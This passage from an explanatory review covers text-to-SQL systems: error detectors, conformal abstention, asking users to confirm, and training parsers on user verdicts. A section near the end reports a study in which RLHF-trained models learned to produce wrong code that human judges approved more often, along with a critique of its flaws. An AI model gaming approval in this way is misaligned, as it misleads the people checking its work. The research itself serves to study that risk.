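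Song and colleagues' detector, Sentinel, consists of two small classifiers trained on the model's reasoning, its earlier queries and the database's replies, as well as the final query. When *c* was 1, Sentinel reduced the share of questions that GPT-4o answered from 84% to 55%, and the accuracy of those answers rose from 54% to 69%. This multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 1.9, as does the user in the opening section who catches half of the wrong queries. When *c* was 9, Sentinel withheld nearly every answer, because it rated only three of them more than 90% likely to be right.

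Sentinel found errors most easily in the transcripts of weak models, which were full of failed queries and hasty fabrications. GPT-4o's wrong answers looked more like its right ones. Song and colleagues warn that this signal may weaken as models improve and their failures become less obvious. Silent errors are therefore likely to be hard for automatic detectors, as well as people, to catch.

### A guarantee for the choice of tables

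Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Text-to-SQL with Adaptive Abstention*, wanted a guarantee that did not depend on a parser's stated confidence. They trained a small language model to list the tables and columns that a question needs. The model's token probabilities were close to 1 whether the list was right or wrong, so a threshold on them would not have separated correct lists from incorrect ones. Instead, they trained classifiers to predict from the model's internal activity when the next token would be a "branching point", where the list departs from the correct one.

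They set the alarm level by conformal prediction, which works roughly as follows:

1. Run a classifier on held-out examples whose correct labels, "branching point" or "no branching point", are known.
2. For each example, record how far the classifier was from giving the correct label a probability of 1.
3. Find the limit that about 90% of these errors do not exceed.
4. For a new token, keep every label that would fall within that limit.

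The labels kept in step 4 include the correct one at least 90% of the time, as long as the new cases resemble the held-out ones. The system stops if the kept labels include "branching point". Chen and colleagues combine the classifiers for five layers of the network, which lowers the guaranteed rate to 80%.

On BIRD, the system chose tables for 68% of the questions, and 98.9% of those choices were right. It declined another 19.1% that it would have got wrong and 12.8% that it would have got right. It therefore caught about 96% of its wrong choices and withheld about 16% of its right ones, a much better result than the detectors for whole queries achieved.

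But the guarantee covers only the detection of branching points. Even when given the right tables and columns, the parser that Chen and colleagues used got only 66% of BIRD queries right. It could count rows instead of cities, or wrongly use an inner join, without being detected. The guarantee also holds only on average, not for any particular question. And it depends on the labels used to set the limit, a problem that *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) examines for labels obtained by running queries.

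Instead of declining, the system can ask the user whether a particular table or column is relevant. Chen and colleagues tested this on ten undergraduates who had never used SQL and ten students who knew it. With the beginners' help, the system chose the right tables for 96.2% of the questions and the right columns for 93.3%, compared with 98.3% and 95.8% with the experts' help. The beginners had most trouble with columns in the hardest questions, where their accuracy fell to 89%. The system showed the tables as code, with names such as "T-BIL" for total bilirubin, so plainer descriptions might have helped.

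### "Did you mean" instead of "no"

Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme also proposed asking before declining. Their system, DidYouMean, runs a program immediately if the parser is confident. Otherwise it asks the user for confirmation, as in their test described earlier. It writes several English versions of the program and shows the user the one the parser is most likely to turn back into the same program. If the user approves, the system can either run the original program or parse the English version and run the result, which may avoid problems such as typos in the request.

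For the 100 low-confidence programs in that test, Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme compared users' decisions with a confidence threshold that refused programs automatically. The last two columns show their results under TrustSQL scoring.

| | Right programs run | Wrong programs run | Score, *c* = 1 | Score, *c* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run everything | 33 | 67 | −34 | −637 |
| Use the confidence threshold | 16 | 16 | 0 | −144 |
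| Ask, then run the original program | 31 | 37 | −6 | −339 |
| Ask, then parse the approved English version | 40 | 28 | 12 | −240 |
| Decline everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Asking the user made the system more useful than the threshold did, but it also let more wrong programs through. Parsing the approved version was the best policy when the penalty for a mistake was no larger than the reward for a right answer. With the penalty *c* above about 1.4, it would have been better to decline all 100 requests.

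This comparison covers only the requests the parser found hardest, and some of the English versions hid differences between programs. Clearer versions could have made asking users worthwhile at higher penalties. Still, the comparison shows that adding a person does not automatically make a system safe. With the threshold, the system ran fewer than half as many wrong programs as the users approved, but it also refused about half of the right ones.

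### Snowflake, Databricks and Microsoft

Commercial assistants handle ambiguous questions in different ways, according to Xu and colleagues, who relied on the companies' documentation. Snowflake's Cortex Analyst rejects questions that its classifier marks as ambiguous. Databricks' Genie asks a clarifying question in situations specified by the people who set it up for an organisation. Microsoft's Fabric data agent relies on similar instructions to handle ambiguity.

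When these assistants do answer, they return one interpretation and state what it is. Whether Genie or Fabric asks the manager about empty departments may therefore depend on whether a colleague foresaw the problem. With Cortex Analyst, it depends on whether the classifier labels "each department" as ambiguous. If the assistant doesn't ask, she must notice from the stated interpretation that something is missing.

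### What a refusal costs

TrustSQL gives an unnecessary refusal a score of 0, as if it did no harm. But someone who gets no answer may have to wait for an analyst, or may turn to a less careful tool that always returns a number. If an unnecessary refusal costs *r* points, an answerable question deserves an answer whenever

*p* > (*c* − *r*) / (1 + *c*).

With *c* at 10 and *r* at 1, the threshold falls from 91% to 82%. A doctor deciding on a dose might accept many refusals to avoid one wrong number, while a manager exploring sales figures might prefer a rough answer that she can check later. The same system could therefore need a different threshold for each user, and a developer cannot choose either threshold without knowing what that user will do with the answer.

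A refusal also does less harm if it explains the problem. CO-OP's corrective replies did this by naming the false assumption. If an assistant tells the manager that the table lists only current staff, she can ask the personnel office for the 2019 figures. If it only asks her to rephrase, she may try several wordings before giving up.

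## Three experiments on improving a parser from its users' verdicts

When a user accepts or rejects an answer, the system can also store the verdict and learn from it. A verdict contains less information than the corrections SPLASH collected in users' own words, or than a choice between results on APEL's tiny databases. But a verdict takes only a click, so a busy system can gather many. If a user accepts a silent error, though, the parser can learn that error.

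### An academic database in three stages

In *Learning a Neural Semantic Parser from User Feedback* (2017), Iyer, Konstas and colleagues built a parser for a database of academic papers without any real questions to train it on. They wrote 22 templates that pair a question with a query and filled them with names from the database. Adding paraphrases brought the total to 1,746 artificial examples.

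The parser then went online in three stages. In each stage, ten new users, all computer science graduate students, asked at least ten questions each and judged the results. If a student accepted a result, the question and the parser's query went straight into the training data. If not, a crowd worker who knew SQL wrote the right query, and the question went in with that query instead. Iyer and colleagues retrained the parser before the next stage.

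The students judged 25% of the queries to be right in the first stage, 53.7% in the second and 63.5% in the third. To help them judge, the screen showed which words the parser had identified as an author, a venue or a year. When possible, it also showed another question that leads to the same query. Students could choose "Incomplete Result" if the query seemed right but the database had gaps, and this counted as accepting the query.

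Iyer and colleagues checked the verdicts from the third stage. The students had rejected 6.1% of the correct queries, mainly because counts and other aggregates were based on incomplete data, and had accepted 6.3% of the wrong ones.

Much of that success was easy, because 22.3% of the queries did not run. Correcting the students' 63.5% for their own mistakes gives a true accuracy of about 65%, so about 35% of the queries were wrong, but only about 12% were wrong and still ran. If the students rejected every query that failed to run, they accepted about 18% of the wrong queries that did run. In a stage with a hundred questions, that would be two queries out of twelve, so the figure is very rough. In one hard-to-notice error that Iyer and colleagues describe, a user asks for papers at the ACL conference in 2016, and the system lists papers from every year of the conference.

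The rise from 25% to 63.5% also doesn't show how much a parser can learn from verdicts alone, because after the first stage, the crowd worker wrote the queries in about three quarters of the new examples. The students' verdicts mostly determined which questions the worker had to handle. In a simulation with perfect verdicts on questions about US geography, an expert would have had to write queries for 54% of the questions if the parser was retrained after every 50 questions, and for 70% if it was retrained after every 150.

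### Yes-or-no statements about a map query

Lawrence and Riezler (2018) did without the expert in *Improving a Neural Semantic Parser by Counterfactual Learning from Human Bandit Feedback*. Their parser answered questions about OpenStreetMap, a geographical database maintained by volunteers. According to the database, the answer to "How many hotels are there in Paris?" is 951, which no user could confirm.

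So people judged the query instead of the answer. A program turned each query into a short list of statements, such as that the town is Paris or that the thing to look for is `tourism: hotel`. The user marked each statement "Yes" or "No", and could hover over a map label to read its description. Eight types of statement covered every query.

Nine users judged a total of 995 queries, each query once. They took 16.4 seconds per query on average, and less than 10 seconds for most. For 531 of the queries, they marked every statement as correct.

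Researchers call this kind of verdict bandit feedback, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler finds out what the chosen machine pays but not what the others would have paid. Similarly, the log records whether users approved the one query they saw, but not the correct query when they rejected it.

### Learning from an old parser's log

The log contains verdicts on the old parser's queries, but the aim is to train a new parser. Lawrence and Riezler call the method counterfactual learning because it has to estimate how well a different parser would have done.

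Let *x*ₜ be a question in the log, *y*ₜ the old parser's query, and *δ*ₜ the verdict, which is 1 if the user approved the whole query and 0 otherwise. Let *π*(*y*ₜ | *x*ₜ) be the probability that the new parser gives to the old query. The plain objective is to make this average as large as possible:

(1/*n*) Σ *δ*ₜ *π*(*y*ₜ | *x*ₜ)

The trouble is that a wrong query contributes zero whatever its probability. A parser can get a high score by copying all the old parser's choices, including the ones that users rejected. The repair is to divide by the total probability that the new parser gives to the logged queries:

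Σ *δ*ₜ *π*(*y*ₜ | *x*ₜ) / Σ *π*(*y*ₜ | *x*ₜ)

Suppose the log has only two questions, and the user approved the first query and rejected the second. The table compares three possible parsers.

| Probability of the approved query | Probability of the rejected query | Plain score | Reweighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.90 |

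The second and third parsers have the same plain score, although the second has learned to repeat a mistake. The reweighted score improves only when the approved query becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

The sum in the denominator covers the whole log, but neural networks train on small batches, here of 80 examples. Lawrence and Riezler therefore recalculated the sum only occasionally, using the parser's settings from an earlier step. This makes training practical but weakens the repair. Between updates the sum is a fixed number, so individual training steps again do not directly make rejected queries less likely. Lawrence and Riezler acknowledge that the shortcut loses the method's formal justification, and they rely on their results to support it.

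The other improvement used the verdicts on individual statements. For "closest Florist from Manchester in walking distance", the old parser wrote `landuse: retail` instead of `shop: florist`. The parser would learn nothing from this example if the whole query got a single verdict, even though the city and the distance were right. Token-level rewards give each token the 1 or 0 of the statement it belongs to, so the parser can learn from the correct parts. Without them, the 464 queries in which users rejected at least one statement would have been almost useless.

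### More feedback or better feedback

Lawrence and Riezler also simulated a much larger log by comparing 22,765 of the old parser's queries with reference queries. They scored the parsers by F1, which combines the share of questions answered correctly with the share of non-empty answers that were correct.

| Training method | Human feedback, 995 queries | Simulated feedback, 22,765 queries |
|---|---|---|
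| Old parser, no further training | 57.45 | 57.45 |
| Ordinary training on fully approved queries | 57.79 | 63.22 |
| Plain objective | 58.04 | 61.80 |
| Reweighted | 58.01 | 62.91 |
| Token-level rewards | 58.11 | 63.85 |
| Token-level rewards, reweighted | 58.44 | 64.41 |

The best method gained 0.99 points from human feedback and 6.96 from simulated feedback. The simulated log was 23 times as large but produced only seven times the gain, so human feedback helped more per query. This may be partly because the first thousand examples usually help more than later ones. Separating the effect of size from that of quality would require simulated feedback on the same 995 queries, which Lawrence and Riezler do not report.

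People fully approved 53.4% of the queries in their log, while the simulation approved 46.3% of those in its log. The same parser wrote both sets, and the gap is too large to be chance if the first thousand questions were typical. Users may have missed some errors. But the simulation accepted only exact copies of the reference query, so it must also have rejected some differently written queries that meant the same thing. The old parser's F1 of 57.45 suggests that this happened fairly often.

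The simulated token rewards were also crude. They came from comparing the two queries position by position, so one extra token near the beginning could make all the later ones count as wrong, a mistake that a person judging statements would not make. The small log is enough to explain the small gain, and nothing in these figures suggests that poor human feedback was the main limit.

### Training on confident guesses

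*An Imitation Game for Learning Semantic Parsers from User Interaction* (Yao, Tang and colleagues, 2020) also avoids asking users whether an answer is right. Its method, NEIL, trains the parser on users' replies to MISP's questions about parts of the query.

In one example, a user wants to know how many teams the basketball player Jalen Rose was on. The parser correctly chooses to count the column `School/Club Team`, but its next choice is to search for his name in the same column. The probability it assigns to this choice is below 0.95, so it prompts the user. The user points it to the column `Player`, and the parser finishes the query.

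The user has answered only one question, but NEIL adds every decision in the query to the training data. It treats decisions above the threshold as correct without checking them. If the user chooses "None of the above", usually because of an earlier mistake, NEIL gives the decision no weight. After every 1,000 questions, it retrains the parser on everything it has collected.

Yao and colleagues analysed what the unchecked decisions could cost. Let *T* be the number of decisions in a query and *ε* the error rate per decision that the best parser of this type could achieve. If experts labelled every decision, the parser would make *Tε* wrong decisions per query on average. For NEIL, the upper limit is approximately

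*T*(*ε* + 2*Tē*) + a constant,

where *ē* is the average probability, over the rounds of training, that the parser is confident and wrong. With five decisions per query and an *ē* of 1%, the extra term allows up to 0.5 additional wrong decisions per query. With ten decisions, it allows up to 2, because a confident mistake early in a query can spoil the examples that follow. The analysis assumes unlimited questions and a mathematical property, convexity, that neural networks lack, so it shows what matters more than how large the damage will be.

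In tests on WikiSQL, NEIL began with a parser trained on 10% of the data and reached 77.6% accuracy, compared with 79.4% when experts labelled all the remaining questions. It needed less than a tenth as many annotations. Starting from 5%, it reached 76.1%, but from 1% it fell far behind, because a poor parser makes more confident mistakes. It also fell well short of full expert labelling on Spider's more complex queries.

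A system that learned only from verdicts on whether its results were right or wrong did worse than NEIL, mainly because wrong queries sometimes returned the right answer and entered the training data. A parser trained only on its own high-confidence queries did much worse than both.

All the users in these tests were simulated and always answered correctly, so the tests isolate the mistakes the parser makes without asking. Yao and colleagues found that their parsers tended to be overconfident, and that more training data did not help. If a parser has high confidence in the inner join, it won't ask the manager about Archive. It will add the join to its training data as a correct decision, and its confidence in the join will be at least as high next time.

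### How missed errors become labels

Systems that do ask about every answer have a similar problem with errors that users cannot see. Suppose a parser answers 10,000 questions and gets 1,500 wrong. In 500 of these, an inner join drops groups like Archive, and users reject only 10% of those queries. They reject 70% of the other 1,000, which contain more obvious mistakes. Overall, they catch half of the errors, like the user in the opening section.

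As in the experiment by Iyer and colleagues, an expert rewrites each rejected query, and accepted queries become training labels. The new training data contain 300 obvious mistakes and 450 faulty inner joins, all labelled as correct. For simplicity, suppose the retrained parser makes exactly these mistakes when it answers 10,000 similar questions, and the cycle repeats.

| | Obvious mistakes | Missing groups | Parser's accuracy | Catch rate |
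|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 500 | 85.0% | 50% |
| After one round | 300 | 450 | 92.5% | 34% |
| After two rounds | 90 | 405 | 95.1% | 21% |
| After three rounds | 27 | 365 | 96.1% | 14% |

The parser improves a great deal. Users are as careful as before, but the share of errors they catch falls from 50% to 14%, because the errors they can see disappear first. After three rounds, 93% of the remaining errors are missing groups. If users also reject 5% of correct queries throughout, the number of rejections falls from 1,175 to about 536, and nine in ten of those are mistaken. A developer who watched only the number of rejections would have little reason to suspect the joins.

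A real parser copies its labels less exactly and can often overcome scattered mistakes, because the correct labels for similar questions outnumber them. This helps much less when users miss the same mistake almost every time. Iyer and colleagues warned that errors that users accept could make a parser worse over time, although three stages with ten people each were too few to observe this.

### Training for approval

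In that example, the parser only copies the errors that users missed. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) goes further by training a model to produce whatever people rate highly, so it could favor errors that are hard to notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using Python programs and questions about long stories.

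Wen and colleagues did not have enough human ratings of programs to train on. In a pilot study, people typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers instead rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. These rewards agreed with human verdicts almost as well as people agreed with each other.

Ten students with Python experience then judged programs from before and after this training, without knowing which were which. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Their approval rate was 14.3 percentage points higher for the later programs, although these were barely more often correct. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, the students approved 29.6% of the earlier programs and 47.9% of the later ones.

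The later programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students relied more on tests. Wrong programs often passed all of the three to five tests a student wrote. In one case, the later program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the earlier one passed 58.3%. The student still thought the later program was better, because the earlier one failed the first simple test. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded programs for passing all the tests, accuracy improved and people mistook wrong programs for correct ones far less often.

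In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the study's code and described serious flaws. In the story task, the software had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The model that gave the rewards did not see the stories, so it could reward a persuasive argument but could not tell whether it was true. With full stories, a newer model and some other changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the misleading pattern disappeared. Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the two versions of the story task and did not repeat the tests with people.

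The programming result has held up better, but it is also uncertain because about a third of the problem descriptions were cut off, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. In a forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, Chandna and colleagues write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if these flaws explained most of the effect on programs. Wen's team replies in the same forum that such cuts are common in practice, and that real judges also lack the time to read long texts. Both sides accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they disagree about how strongly ordinary training produces the behaviour.

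### Memory instead of retraining

Recent text-to-SQL systems mostly leave the language model unchanged and store what they learn from users as examples or written notes, which they add to later prompts. A wrong note can do the same damage as a wrong label, but people can read and delete it.

*GenEdit* (Maamari, Landy and Mhedhbi, 2025) describes a system for companies that turns a user's comment into suggested changes to a shared collection of examples and instructions. The collection might explain how the company calculates "QoQFP", its abbreviation for quarter-over-quarter financial performance. The user can try the changes on the original question. The changes take effect for everyone only after they pass tests on earlier questions and a person approves them, and the company can undo them later.

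OpenAI uses a similar memory in a data agent for its own staff. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) explains that the agent offers to save a correction for one user or for everyone. It warns that faulty joins and unhandled missing values can "silently invalidate results", and that an agent that keeps learning can get worse as easily as better. To detect any decline, OpenAI continuously compares the agent's answers with those of hand-written queries for important questions. This check does not depend on users noticing errors, but it covers only the questions someone thought to include. If none of them involves an empty department, the agent could learn the manager's inner join and still pass.

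Figures from real use are scarce and mostly measure user satisfaction. *Text-to-SQL for Enterprise Data Analytics* (2025) reports on a company chatbot with more than 300 weekly users. In a survey, 39% of respondents rated its queries as correct or needing only minor changes. Adding example queries and descriptions of the data, some of them from users, raised the share of correct or nearly correct queries from 9% to 49%. The survey cannot show how many of the queries users liked were wrong.

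Controlled tests have avoided the problem by using perfect feedback. In *Continual Learning of Domain Knowledge from Human Feedback in Text-to-SQL*, a memory of earlier corrections raised accuracy on new BIRD questions from 32.4% to 51.3%. But GPT-4o, not a person, gave the feedback, and it could see the reference query. The researchers leave mistaken feedback to future work.

Other designs would trust users' verdicts directly. The clinical system by Chowdhury and Anvekar stores approved queries and also makes new examples by changing one element of an existing query and having a language model describe the new query. If a doctor approves a query with a hidden error, some of the new examples could contain the same error.

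In *TAHOE*, Chen, Song and Li (2026) propose showing users several candidate queries and treating the accepted ones as correct. The system would compare these with rejected candidates that gave different results and write hints for later queries. If the manager accepted the table without Archive and rejected the one with it, TAHOE would learn to avoid the outer join. It could store this as her personal preference, and it can keep conflicting hints, so the mistake need not spread to her colleagues. In a test with reference queries in place of users, TAHOE's hints raised GPT-5.5's accuracy from 62% to 79% on the 113 questions TAHOE had learned from, with smaller gains on new ones. Chen and colleagues have not yet tested the version that learns from people.
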